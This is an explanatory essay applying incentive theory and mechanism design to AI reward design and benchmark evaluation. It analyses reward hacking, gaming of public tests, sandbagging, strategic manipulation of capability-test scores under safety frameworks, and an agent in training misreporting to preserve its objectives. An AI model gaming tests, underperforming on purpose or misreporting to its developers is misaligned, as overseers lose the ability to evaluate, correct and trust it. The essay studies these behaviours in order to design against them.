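Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied how much the designer loses by rewarding something other than the goal. The answer depends on whether the agent's effort moves the measure and the goal together. In a simple version, the agent sees what kind of task it has before deciding how hard to work, and effort *a* costs it *a*²/2. A unit of effort adds *v* to the goal and *p* to the measure, and both vary from task to task in ways the designer cannot see. At the best rate of pay, the designer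 gets a fraction

E[*vp*]² / (E[*v*²] × E[*p*²])

of the surplus that would be possible if the goal itself were measurable. E stands for the average over tasks. Suppose a coding agent's effort always adds 1 to the number of tests passed, but adds 2 to the program's real usefulness on half of the tasks and nothing on the other half. The fraction is then one half. The agent works equally hard on both kinds of task, although it can tell which half of the work is useless.

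Baker's fraction depends on how extra effort changes the measure and the goal, so the fraction can be low even if the measure and the goal were closely correlated in past data.

### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

In March 2026, Wang and Huang, in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to reward hacking, where an AI system earns a high measured score without achieving the goal. They describe the quality of an output by *N* dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only *K*. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all *N* as if it gave each dimension the weight

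λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)*w* if not.

Here *w* is the weight the designer gives the dimension and *r* is its weight in the reward. λ, a number between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows the reward rather than the designer's goal. Dividing the agent's weight by *w* gives a *distortion index* for each dimension. The index is lowest, at 1 − λ, for the dimensions the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will neglect those dimensions and will not make the best use of its effort.

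Suppose λ = 0.5 and the designer values three dimensions equally, with *w* = 1. The reward gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, agreeableness 2 and security 0, so their indices are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent puts 18% of its effort into accuracy, 73% into agreeableness and 8% into security, instead of a third into each. Total quality is about 9% below its maximum. An employer could rarely forecast this for a person, but a developer can often calculate *r* directly from the reward model before releasing the agent.

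Wang and Huang's conclusions need more than their stated assumptions, which they present as ones that no alignment researcher would deny. They count any single overall score as covering one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator, and infer that it leaves almost everything uncontrolled. But a single score that weighted every dimension exactly as the designer does would cause no distortion, as Baker's fraction implies. Real reward models never get the weights exactly right, so some distortion is likely, but the number of dimensions in the score is a poor guide to how much.

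A measured dimension can have an index above 1 without getting too much effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim. In the example above, raising the reward weight on accuracy to 2 and the weight on agreeableness to 5 gives accuracy an index of 1.5. Accuracy still gets only 20% of the effort, because agreeableness earns a much higher reward.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as an agent gains more tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. Five checks per tool would then cover 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools, but only 10% for 100 tools.

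That conclusion does not follow from their own model. If λ stays at 0.5, the reward gives each measured dimension twice its true weight, and quality is again the square root of effort, then the share of achievable quality lost is 2% with 10 tools, about 10% with 100, and 2% again with 1,000. With 1,000 tools, the evaluation covers so little that the agent's own concern for the goal guides most of its effort, as it does for the contractor on a fixed price. With λ at 0.99, the losses for the same numbers of tools are 5%, 67% and 85%. The warning about tools therefore applies mainly to agents that care about little except their score.

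Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but they propose giving one model progressively larger sets of tools and measuring quality on dimensions the evaluation does not cover. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will gain more by making its outputs harder to evaluate than by improving them.

### Gaming ability as a second unknown

Agents also differ in how easily they can inflate a measure, and the designer usually cannot see this either. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives each agent two hidden traits. Its *natural action* is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and its *gaming ability* is how easily it can raise its action above that level. A high score may come from either trait. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

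A measure can become less informative to one user when others start using it. If landlords start checking credit scores, for instance, people have more reason to manage their scores, and banks may learn less from those scores. Similarly, a benchmark that guides one company's purchases may become less informative to that company once the whole market relies on it.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how a designer should respond when agents can inflate their scores. Suppose the designer wants each agent's allocation, such as its search ranking or the importance of its task, to equal its true quality *q*. The designer sees only a score and allocates *w* for each point. Inflating the score by *b* points gains the agent *wb* but reduces its payoff by *b*²/(2*g*), where *g* is its gaming ability. The agent's best choice is therefore *b* = *wg*, which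 makes its score *q* + *wg*.

The allocation is *w* times the score, or *wq* + *w*²*g*. It misses the true quality by (1 − *w*)*q* − *w*²*g*. If *q* and *g* are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and the designer corrects for the average amount of inflation, the average squared error is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

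A naive designer studies scores from before any reward existed, finds that they equal quality, and sets *w* = 1. Agents respond, and the error is 1, the same as if the designer had ignored the scores and treated everyone alike. The designer then collects new data and re-estimates. When the current weight is *w*, the weight that best fits the resulting scores is 1/(1 + *w*²), so the designer moves to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at about 0.68. This weight best fits the data it produces, and its error is about 0.318. But a designer who announces a weight of 0.59 in advance and keeps to it gets an error of 0.289.

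| Weight | How the designer arrives at it | Error left even by the best use of the scores | Extra error from the weight chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the scores | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | Keeps re-estimating until nothing changes | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | Trusts data from before the reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

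Relying less on the scores helps because agents then inflate them less. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores available, so lowering it slightly loses hardly any information. Lowering it by 0.01 adds about 0.0004 to the error in the fourth column of the table but subtracts about 0.006 from the error in the third. Further reductions help until the weight reaches 0.59, where the two effects balance.

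However, once agents have produced their scores in response to a weight of 0.59, the designer will be tempted to switch to 0.74, which fits those scores best and would cut the error to 0.258. If agents expect the switch, they will inflate their scores more from the start, and the designer will end up back at 0.68. The designer therefore needs to commit to 0.59 in advance, for example through a contract or a published rule that is hard to change.

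A designer with competitors may not be able to do this. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully. In such a market, the predicted outcome is 0.68, and reaching 0.59 would require regulation or an agreement among the banks.

Suppose higher stakes lead every agent to inflate its score twice as much for a given weight. The error then becomes (1 − *w*)² + 4*w*⁴. Without commitment, the designer settles on a weight of 0.5, and the error is 0.5. With commitment, the best weight is about 0.42, and the error is 0.461.

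Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on the score has limits. They consider only linear rules and assume that inflating a score produces nothing of value. They also note that their conclusion can reverse if the designer cares enough about the ability to game the score. A college might value this ability, for example, because students who are good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses.

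### Gaming and real improvement

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name *strategic classification*, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. The designer publishes a rule that accepts some agents and rejects others, and agents spend money or effort to change their observable features so that they get accepted.

Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true score is at least 60, and any applicant would inflate their score by up to 10 points to be accepted. The lender can set the cutoff at 70. Applicants with a true score of 60 or more will reach it and the rest will not try, so the lender makes no mistakes. But honest applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 now have to inflate their scores to get the acceptance they deserve.

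This works because everyone can inflate their score by the same amount. If some applicants can add 20 points and others only 10, no single cutoff sorts both groups correctly. A cutoff of 70 accepts applicants in the first group with a true score of 50. Raising it to 80 keeps them out but rejects applicants in the second group with a true score of 65.

Charles Goodhart returned to the subject in work with Christopher Hennessy on machine learning under manipulation. Their approach is *structural*, meaning that they model why agents change their data and use the model to predict what agents will do under a new rule. The designer can then adjust the rule before using it. Frankel and Kartik describe this work as adapting standard methods, such as regressions that penalise large coefficients, to certain kinds of manipulation. Most of the analysis concerns cases where the designer can correct for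 manipulation without losing information. For instance, if every agent in the linear model had a gaming ability of 1, each score would be *q* + *w*, and the designer could subtract *w*.

A structural model is therefore most useful when agents respond to incentives in the same way. Many copies of one AI model may do so, but agents from different developers are less likely to. The structural model also requires that larger distortions take more effort or other resources, so it does not apply to the stated probabilities in the running example.

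Some of what an agent does to raise its score can be useful, though all of it has counted as waste in the discussion so far. A student can raise a test score by learning the subject or by cheating, and a designer who relies less on the score discourages both. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan allow for both responses in their work on how classifiers induce effort. The designer's problem is then to make improvement more attractive than cheating.

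For example, a coding agent might earn points on public tests, which it can read, and on hidden tests. An hour spent writing code that recognises the public tests adds 3 points to the public score and nothing to the hidden one. An hour of real repairs adds 2 points to each. If only the public tests count, the agent scores higher by gaming them. If the hidden tests carry more than a third of the total weight, it scores higher by making real repairs. The designer can therefore change what the agent works on by shifting weight to the hidden tests, without reducing the overall reward.

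### Secrecy and diversification

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several remedies, including secret metrics. Agents cannot game a metric they don't know, and if they understand the goal, they may work towards it in the hope that the metric will reflect it. But agents learn the metric over time by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers whose own performance depends on the results may leak the details. Secret metrics therefore work best when the designer uses them once and replaces them, as schools do with exam questions. Even then, students who know what kinds of questions usually come up have an advantage.

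A designer can also decide part of the metric after the agents have acted, for example by dropping a measure they turn out to have gamed. This makes gaming riskier, but it delays feedback and allows the designer to favour some agents. Manheim suggests limiting the discretion to part of the metric and giving it to someone with no stake in the outcome.

Diversification means rewarding several measures that capture different parts of the goal or have different weaknesses. Suppose the designer in the linear model splits the weight *w* equally between two scores, and an agent's ability to game one is unrelated to its ability to game the other. Each score carries half the weight, so agents inflate it half as much, and the inflations partly cancel out. The error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴/8. With the best weight, about 0.85, it falls to 0.088, compared with 0.289 for a single score.

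If one trick inflates both scores, adding the second score leaves the error at 0.289. Manheim similarly notes that testing more subjects in schools does not help if pupils cheat on every test. Extra measures also take time to collect and may leave agents unsure what to aim for. He does not estimate how much gaming each remedy prevents.

Another suggestion is to reward agents for reaching a standard instead of for scoring as high as possible. This removes the pressure to go to extremes, but the standard can itself become a target. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

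### Randomised tests

With randomisation, the rules are public but agents can't predict how they will be applied. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg argue that random decisions can improve accuracy in strategic classification and reduce the resources agents use for manipulation. When an agent has several tasks and doesn't know which one will count, it has a reason to work on all of them.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) applies this idea to AI benchmarks. The evaluator wants models that perform well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others, such as a safety problem it found in its own testing. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that any such test could omit a task that makes the developer's chosen model worse for society than another available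 model.

Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its tasks private and scores each model on one drawn at random. The developer then maximises its expected score, given its beliefs about what the evaluator might test. If the developer thinks the evaluator may know about the safety problem, it has a reason to fix the problem, even if the evaluator is unaware of it. The extra coverage comes from the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows. The developer still neglects problems that neither side has thought of.

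Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss by 4*B* × TV. *B* is the most that the choice of model can change any task score. TV, the total variation distance, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how far the developer's beliefs about the tasks' importance are from the truth. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, the bound is informative only when TV is below one quarter, so it doesn't help when the developer's beliefs are badly wrong.

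The main cost of randomisation is noise. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks from a pool of *n*, and a model's scores across the pool have variance σ², the variance of its published score is

(σ²/*k*) × (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1).

If scores across a pool of 90 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.2, a model's score on a one-task test has that same standard deviation. Using ten tasks reduces it to 0.06, and using thirty reduces it to 0.03. If two models differ by 0.03 in true average performance, a one-task test will rank them correctly only slightly more than half the time. Giving both models the same tasks removes some of the noise, but customers would still see scores jump from one round to the next.

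Drawing more tasks per round makes scores steadier but reveals the pool faster. In the repeated version of the model, the developer sees which tasks came up and updates its beliefs, so the bound on the loss depends on the total number of tasks revealed. With 400 tasks in all, the bound stops being informative after about 133 have been revealed, which takes 133 rounds at one task per round but 14 at ten per round.

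To counter this, the evaluator has to keep finding and filling gaps in its coverage, using sources such as audits and user reports of failures. Truong and colleagues simulated the process with a pool of 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, of which the evaluator initially knew four. Without correction, the loss from the developer's learning grew over 200 rounds, and faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose and then fell. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely, which is how many public benchmarks operate. The simulated developers were simple optimisers choosing a mix of skills, so the results illustrate the theory but do not show how real companies respond.

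Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10% per round and a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives between one and two tasks. It treats a unit of variance as being as bad as a unit of lost social value, but an evaluator whose customers need stable rankings would choose many more tasks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully model the practical drawbacks of noise, and that private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to audit. Correction may also be slow. HELM, a long-running public leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

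Secrecy and randomisation work by making an agent unsure where to direct its effort. They do not help the coordinator in the running example, because overstating a probability takes no effort. If the coordinator hides its cutoff or draws it at random, an agent that wants the task will state a probability of 1, which passes any cutoff. A second self-assessment would be inflated too. The coordinator has to make overstating worse for the agent, for example by tying its payment to whether the task succeeds.

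## A reward rule as a mechanism

Economists have a general method for finding rules under which participants do best by reporting honestly, or for showing that no such rule exists. They treat any reward rule as a *mechanism*, a rule fixed in advance that turns reports into decisions and rewards. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1960, who later shared a Nobel prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that prize, describes a mechanism in Hurwicz's sense as a system in which participants send messages and a rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

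A designer can create a mechanism without meaning to. When a developer trains a model on user ratings, the model's answers are the messages and the changes to its parameters are the outcome. Bergemann and colleagues read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the same way. The frameworks are public commitments that map a model's scores on capability tests to permissions, including whether it can be released, so a strategic model could choose its permissions by choosing its scores.

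A *direct* mechanism asks each agent for its type. An *indirect* mechanism asks for something else, such as bids, test answers or finished work. A direct mechanism is usually called incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting when the others are honest. A stricter version requires honesty to be a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is at least as good for the agent as any other report, whatever the others do.

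Adversarial Goodhart happens when a designer relies on a mechanism that is not incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility does not protect against the other variants, because honest agents can still be wrong about themselves and a proxy can still omit part of the goal.

### The revelation principle

The designer could use countless mechanisms, with any kind of message and any number of rounds. By the *revelation principle*, the designer need only consider incentive-compatible direct mechanisms in which every agent reports honestly, because any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of one of these. Allan Gibbard proved the first version in 1973, for dominant strategies. Myerson and several others independently extended it to agents who are uncertain about one another, and in 1982 Myerson added hidden actions. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*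 (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) revisits the setting with hidden actions, where the designer observes neither the agents' types nor their actions.

The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which an agent of type *t* sends the message *m*(*t*). In a second mechanism, the agent reports its type, and a report of *t* leads to the same outcome as *m*(*t*) did in the first. If an agent of type *t* could gain by reporting *t*′ instead, it could also have gained in the first mechanism by sending *m*(*t*′), which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the second mechanism, and the outcome is the same.

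If agents also take hidden actions, the second mechanism computes what each agent would have done and recommends that action. Incentive compatibility then requires obedience as well as honesty, and the rule must also deter agents from misreporting and then disobeying. The intuition is that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself" (Myerson, 2007, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*).

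In the running example, every agent that wants the task states at least 0.8. The equivalent honest mechanism asks each agent for its true belief, raises any lower number to 0.8 on the agent's behalf, and then assigns the task. An agent that believes 0.3 can say so and still get the task, so the coordinator is no better off than before, even though no agent lies.

The principle is therefore more useful for showing that a goal cannot be achieved than for getting agents to report honestly. If no honest direct mechanism achieves the designer's goal, no other proxy based on the same information will either.

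### What private information costs

Suppose a task is worth 10 to the designer and costs the agent either 2 or 4, with equal probability. Only the agent knows its cost. A designer who also knew the cost would pay exactly that much and net either 8 or 6, for an average of 7.

A designer who doesn't know the cost might offer to pay whatever cost the agent reports. Every agent then reports 4, whatever its true cost, and the designer nets 6. A flat payment of 4 also nets the designer 6, but no agent lies because the designer doesn't ask for its cost. With a flat payment of 2, the agent accepts only if its cost is 2, so the designer nets 8 half the time, or 4 on average.

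The gap between 7 and 6 is the *information rent*, the extra payoff an agent gets because the designer does not know its type. An agent with a cost of 2 is paid 4 and keeps 2, so the rent averages 1. Under the flat payment, the agent no longer lies but still receives this rent.

The revelation principle shows that a cleverer rule won't help. It is enough to check honest direct mechanisms, and the designer will want to give the task to any agent that reports a cost of 2. Let *q* be the chance that an agent reporting 4 gets the task. That agent needs an average payment of at least 4*q*, or it will refuse to take part. An agent with a cost of 2 could also report 4, collect the 4*q* and spend only 2*q*. To keep it honest, the designer has to leave it a profit of at least 2*q*. The designer's average payoff is then at most

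½(10 − 2 − 2*q*) + ½(10*q* − 4*q*) = 4 + 2*q*.

This reaches its maximum of 6 when *q* is 1. No interview, questionnaire or bargaining procedure can do better unless it uses information beyond the agent's own reports.

If the task is worth only 5, the same calculation gives 1.5 − 0.5*q*, and the best choice is *q* = 0. The designer should offer 2 and go without the task if the agent refuses. This avoids paying the rent but gives up useful work, since an agent with a cost of 4 could do a task worth 5. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same trade-off in the regulation of monopolies. A regulator who cannot see a firm's costs has to balance keeping the firm's profits down against encouraging it to produce enough.

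Adding a second agent helps. Two agents with independent costs each quote a price for the task worth 10, and the designer assigns it to the agent with the lower quote but pays the higher quote. Quoting its true cost is now a dominant strategy for each agent, because its quote affects whether it wins but not what it receives if it does. The designer pays 2 if both costs are 2 and otherwise pays 4, for an average payment of 3.5 and a net gain of 6.5. This works only if the agents don't agree in advance to quote 4.

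The designer may lose nothing by giving an AI agent this rent, because, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, raising an AI agent's reward need not involve any money. If the agent works for a number in a training program, the developer can set that number to 4 every time. The designer does give something up when the agent wants something the designer also values, such as computing time, access to systems or, in the running example, the task itself.

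Private information can also destroy value without anyone collecting it as rent. In an example by Myerson, a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with each value equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. A seller who values the object at $0 makes $30 on average by being honest. The same seller could claim $80 and get a price of $90 half the time, or $45 on average, so the seller lies.

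Myerson repairs the plan by making the lie less profitable. If one party reports an eager value ($0 or $100) and the other a reluctant one ($80 or $20), the mediator recommends trade only five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant party no profit. The eager seller then expects $33.33 whether honest or lying. As a result, one time in twelve, the two sides miss a trade that would have benefited both. A mediator who cannot subsidise the trade has to accept some loss of this kind.

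Honesty is not a dominant strategy under the repaired plan. If the seller saw that the buyer had reported $100, falsely claiming $80 would earn the seller $66.67 on average, instead of $50 for reporting honestly. The plan works only if neither party sees the other's report before submitting its own, which is a practical concern for AI agents that share a message channel.

### What the principle leaves open

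The revelation principle doesn't guarantee that the designer can reach the goal, as the cost example shows. It also doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium. If the designer pays a flat 4 and asks for the agent's cost only for the record, the agent does equally well whatever it reports, so lying is also an equilibrium.

The problem is worse with several agents, because what each one does depends on what it expects the others to do. In a double auction, buyers and sellers name prices at the same time and trade if the buyer's price is higher. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that this auction has infinitely many equilibria. Traders' gains range from nothing in the worst equilibrium to as much as any mechanism allows in the best. Maskin founded *implementation theory* in 1977 to find mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good. In their theory of AI agents, Bergemann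 and colleagues mostly require only that the desired behaviour be one of the equilibria. They leave stronger guarantees, which might deter collusion, to future work.

The designer must also keep to the rule after seeing the reports. Suppose the agent will do two tasks, and the designer promises to pay 4 for each and asks the agent to report its true cost. If the agent reports a cost of 2, the designer will be tempted to offer only 2 for the second task. An agent that expects this will report 4. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Likewise, a developer may promise not to retrain a model that admits to a fault, but the admission gives the developer a reason to break the promise.

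The simple form of the principle assumes a single designer. An AI agent may answer to its developer, to a company that deploys it and to a user. When each offers its own rewards, the agent's best response to one offer depends on the others, and asking the agent only for its type may no longer be enough.

### Talk without rewards

A designer who can neither commit to a rule nor attach a reward to the report must rely on *cheap talk*, messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and bind nobody. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Cheap Talk*, an MIT economics lecture, that such games always have a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. If the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth is, babbling may be the only equilibrium. The coordinator is in this position when it only asks agents for their chances of success, because every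 agent wants the task.

In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), when the two sides' interests partly agree, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Suppose a coding agent knows how long a job will take, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The designer wants to reserve exactly that much computing time, and the agent wants 6 minutes more. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the time reserved and the time it wants.

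The agent can credibly say whether the job takes more or less than 18 minutes, but not exactly how long it takes. If the designer believed exact reports, an agent that needed 30 minutes would ask for 36. Told only the range, the designer reserves the average for that range, which is 9 minutes for a short job and 39 for a long one. An agent whose job takes exactly 18 minutes would like 24, which is 15 minutes from both, so it is indifferent. Agents with shorter jobs prefer to say "short", and those with longer jobs prefer "long".

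In this example, each interval has to be 24 minutes longer than the one before, which is four times the agent's bias, so a third interval would not fit into the hour. If the agent wanted only 3 extra minutes, three intervals would fit. With a bias of 15 minutes or more, the agent could convey nothing.

Commitment helps even when the designer cannot pay. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a designer who lets the agent choose its own action up to a cap. In the example, the best cap is 54 minutes, which gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5.6 minutes, compared with 10.5 with the two-interval message and about 17 with no communication. The designer has to grant a request for 36 minutes in full, even when tempted to cut it to 30, because agents would respond to cuts by asking for more.

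Comparisons can also be more credible than absolute ratings. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one of them. The seller can honestly say which is better, because that makes a sale more likely. Similarly, the coordinator could ask an agent which of two tasks it is more likely to complete. If its chances on the two tasks are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the task it names has an average chance of 2/3 of being completed, compared with 1/2 for a task picked at random.

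The agent has no reason to lie as long as it doesn't care which task it gets. But if it gets slightly more from one task than the other, it will name that one regardless of its chances of success. Wolitzky raises this objection to all equilibria that rely on this indifference, and considers it unclear how robust they are.

### Rules that no honest mechanism can carry out

Designers sometimes ask several agents to rank options, for example by having models vote on which plan to follow. Suppose five agents vote on plans A, B and C, and the plan with the most votes wins. Two agents prefer A and two prefer B. The fifth likes C best and B second. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, so the fifth agent does better by voting for B.

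No other voting rule avoids the problem entirely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that among procedures that don't involve chance, only trivial ones can guarantee every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. Mark Satterthwaite reached a similar result in 1975. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule can select any of three or more options and honesty is always a dominant strategy, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one participant's favourite option always wins.

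The theorem requires honesty to be optimal for every possible set of preferences, and it does not allow payments. Dropping either condition allows better rules. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found the best-known rule with payments in the early 1970s. Suppose three teams are considering a shared server that costs 10 and is worth 5, 4 and 3 to them. They buy it if their reported values add up to more than 10. Each team then pays the cost minus the total value the other two reported, which comes to 3, 2 and 1.

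A team's report affects whether the purchase goes ahead but not what the team pays if it does, so reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. But the payments add up to only 6, and somebody else has to supply the remaining 4. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says the rule's main drawback is that it doesn't balance the budget.

Even unlimited payments cannot make every policy honest. Jean-Charles Rochet found the exact test in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). A policy assigns an action or outcome *a*(*t*) to each type *t*, and *U*(*t*, *a*) is what type *t* gets from *a* before any payment. Payments that make honesty optimal exist if and only if every circle of types *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, returning to *t*₁, satisfies

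∑ₖ [*U*(*t*ₖ, *a*(*t*ₖ)) − *U*(*t*ₖ, *a*(*t*ₖ₊₁))] ≥ 0.

If the types in the circle would be better off in total when each took the next type's outcome in place of its own, no payments can keep them all honest. Honesty requires each type to prefer its own outcome and payment to the next type's. When these conditions are added together, every payment appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the formula.

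Suppose the agent with a cost of 4 has the higher cost because it checks its work, and the designer wants to give the task only to careful agents like this one. In the formula, the careful agent contributes −4 because it does the task instead of nothing. The careless agent contributes 2 because it avoids the task's cost. The sum is −2, so the policy fails. Any payment large enough to attract the careful agent also attracts the careless one, which has lower costs. The designer needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the work.

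When types differ along a single dimension, such as cost, checking pairs of types is usually enough to tell whether payments can keep agents honest. When types differ along several dimensions, checking pairs can miss failures. Suppose three types of agent are each assigned a different task. The first values the second's task 1 more than its own, the second values the third's 1 more, and the third values the first's 1 more. Each values the remaining task 2 less than its own. Every pair passes, because if two agents swapped tasks, one would gain 1 and the other would lose 2. But to keep all three honest, the designer would have to pay the first at least 1 more than the second, the second at least 1 more than the third, and the third at least 1 more than the first, which is impossible.

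Rochet's condition assumes that every type can imitate every other. If some lies are impossible, as when a weak agent cannot pass a hard test, fewer cycles of types need to be checked and more policies become feasible.

### Goals that nobody can write down

All of these results assume that the designer can at least rank outcomes. AI designers often cannot, and some critics see this as the deeper problem. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, refers to a version of this argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who in 2018 described AI alignment as a problem of incomplete contracting.

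An incomplete contract omits things that matter, because the parties did not foresee them or because no court could check them. Contracts between people are nearly always incomplete, but law and custom supply many of the missing terms. A programmer hired to speed up a database knows not to delete the customer records, even if the contract never mentions them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to build AI systems that can fill such gaps in a similar way.

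Mechanism design is useful when the designer knows what matters but can't measure it. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, the reward depends only on what an evaluator can measure about the agent's action and the state of the world, so it never has to include the designer's own payoff. If the evaluator can measure neither, rewards are futile. If the evaluator can measure the state but not the action, rewards based on the scoring methods discussed later can draw out what the agent believes, but not what it wants or is able to do. If the evaluator can measure both exactly, the designer can get the best possible outcome. Most real evaluations fall somewhere in between, and the theory can help estimate the value of better measurements.

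The theory helps much less with outcomes the designer hasn't thought of, because the model doesn't include a value for them. *Robust* mechanism design looks for rules that work across a wide range of unknown circumstances. For example, Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a designer who does not know everything an agent can do gets the best guarantee from a linear contract, such as a fixed share of the output. But as AISI points out, his result assumes that no available action would severely harm the designer, and that is a risky assumption to make about an AI agent that could, for example, delete the customer records.

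Filling gaps as a person would is also only a partial answer. A human contractor respects unwritten terms partly because courts and future customers enforce them. An AI agent might understand that its user wants to keep the records and still get more reward by deleting them. It then has private information and its own objective, so the designer still has to choose a rule that gives it a reason to behave well.

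As AISI notes, AI developers can change an agent's objectives through training, in response to what it has done. Designers in economic models usually lack this option. Successful training could remove the conflict of interest, so that developers would no longer need a clever reward rule. But an agent that knows it is in training may want to keep its current objectives. Because its reports affect its future objectives as well as its current reward, it can then have a further reason to misreport.

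## Agents that hide their abilities or preferences

The agents in the last section each had one kind of private information, such as a cost or a favourite plan, but an AI agent's abilities and preferences may both be private. A low score on an ability test could then come from a weak agent or from a strong one that prefers to look weak. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Even the critical review *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that experiments have documented it in language models.

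Economists would treat sandbagging as a problem of *screening*, or designing a rule that leads different types of agent to reveal their types through their choices. Whether a strong agent reveals its ability depends on how the designer will use the score.

### Evidence that agents can withhold but not forge

A good pianist can play badly on purpose, but a bad pianist cannot play well. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, borrow this example from Myerson to explain how passing a test differs from failing one. A designer can reserve a prize for agents that pass, but not for agents that fail, because able agents would then fail deliberately. Likewise, a company can use a test to limit a powerful tool to agents that have a skill, but not to agents that lack it.

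In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) dropped the usual assumption that any type of agent can imitate any other, and let the reports an agent can make depend on its true type. Bergemann and colleagues build on this idea by assuming that agents can hide abilities but not fake them. In their main illustration, one type can pass as another if it can take every action the other can and learns at least as much about the world. There may not be any evidence of an agent's motives, so a biased agent may be able to claim to be unbiased.

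The revelation principle can fail when reports are restricted. Suppose one coding agent knows Python and Java, a second knows Java and Rust, and a third knows Rust and Python. The designer wants to give a job to either of the first two but not to the third. The designer uses a Python test to check a claim to be the first agent, a Java test for the second, and a Rust test for the third. If the designer relies on honest reports backed by these tests, the third agent can claim to be the first, pass the Python test and get the job. Giving the job to anyone who passes the Java test selects the right two agents, but the first agent then has to present itself as the second. Ball and Kattwinkel adapt a more abstract version of this example from Green and Laffont.

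Green and Laffont found the condition that rules such cases out. If one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, the first must be able to pass as the third. Wittman and a co-author (2001) suggested that the condition may be too restrictive and studied rules under which agents need not be truthful. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the condition holds, which is reasonable if agents can present all their evidence at once. In the example, an agent that passes both the Python and the Java tests has proved which type it is.

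### Honesty and obedience

An AI agent usually acts after it reports, and it may learn something new in between. As with the hidden actions in the last section, the rule then has to make the agent obey as well as report honestly, and guarding against disobedience and dishonesty separately is not enough.

Suppose a company wants an agent to patch a faulty module instead of rewriting it. A weak agent can only patch, while a strong agent can do either and privately gains 3 from rewriting. The company pays an agent that reports being strong 4 for a patch and nothing for a rewrite. It pays an agent that reports being weak 2 whatever it does, on the assumption that such an agent can only patch. The strong agent's payoffs are:

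| The strong agent reports being | If it patches | If it rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 3 |
| Weak | 2 | 5 |

If a strong agent only lies about its ability, its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If it only rewrites the module, its payoff falls to 3. But if it lies and then rewrites the module, its payoff rises to 5. Economists call this a *double deviation*. The company can prevent it by forbidding any agent that reports being weak from rewriting the module. Honest weak agents lose nothing, because they couldn't rewrite it anyway.

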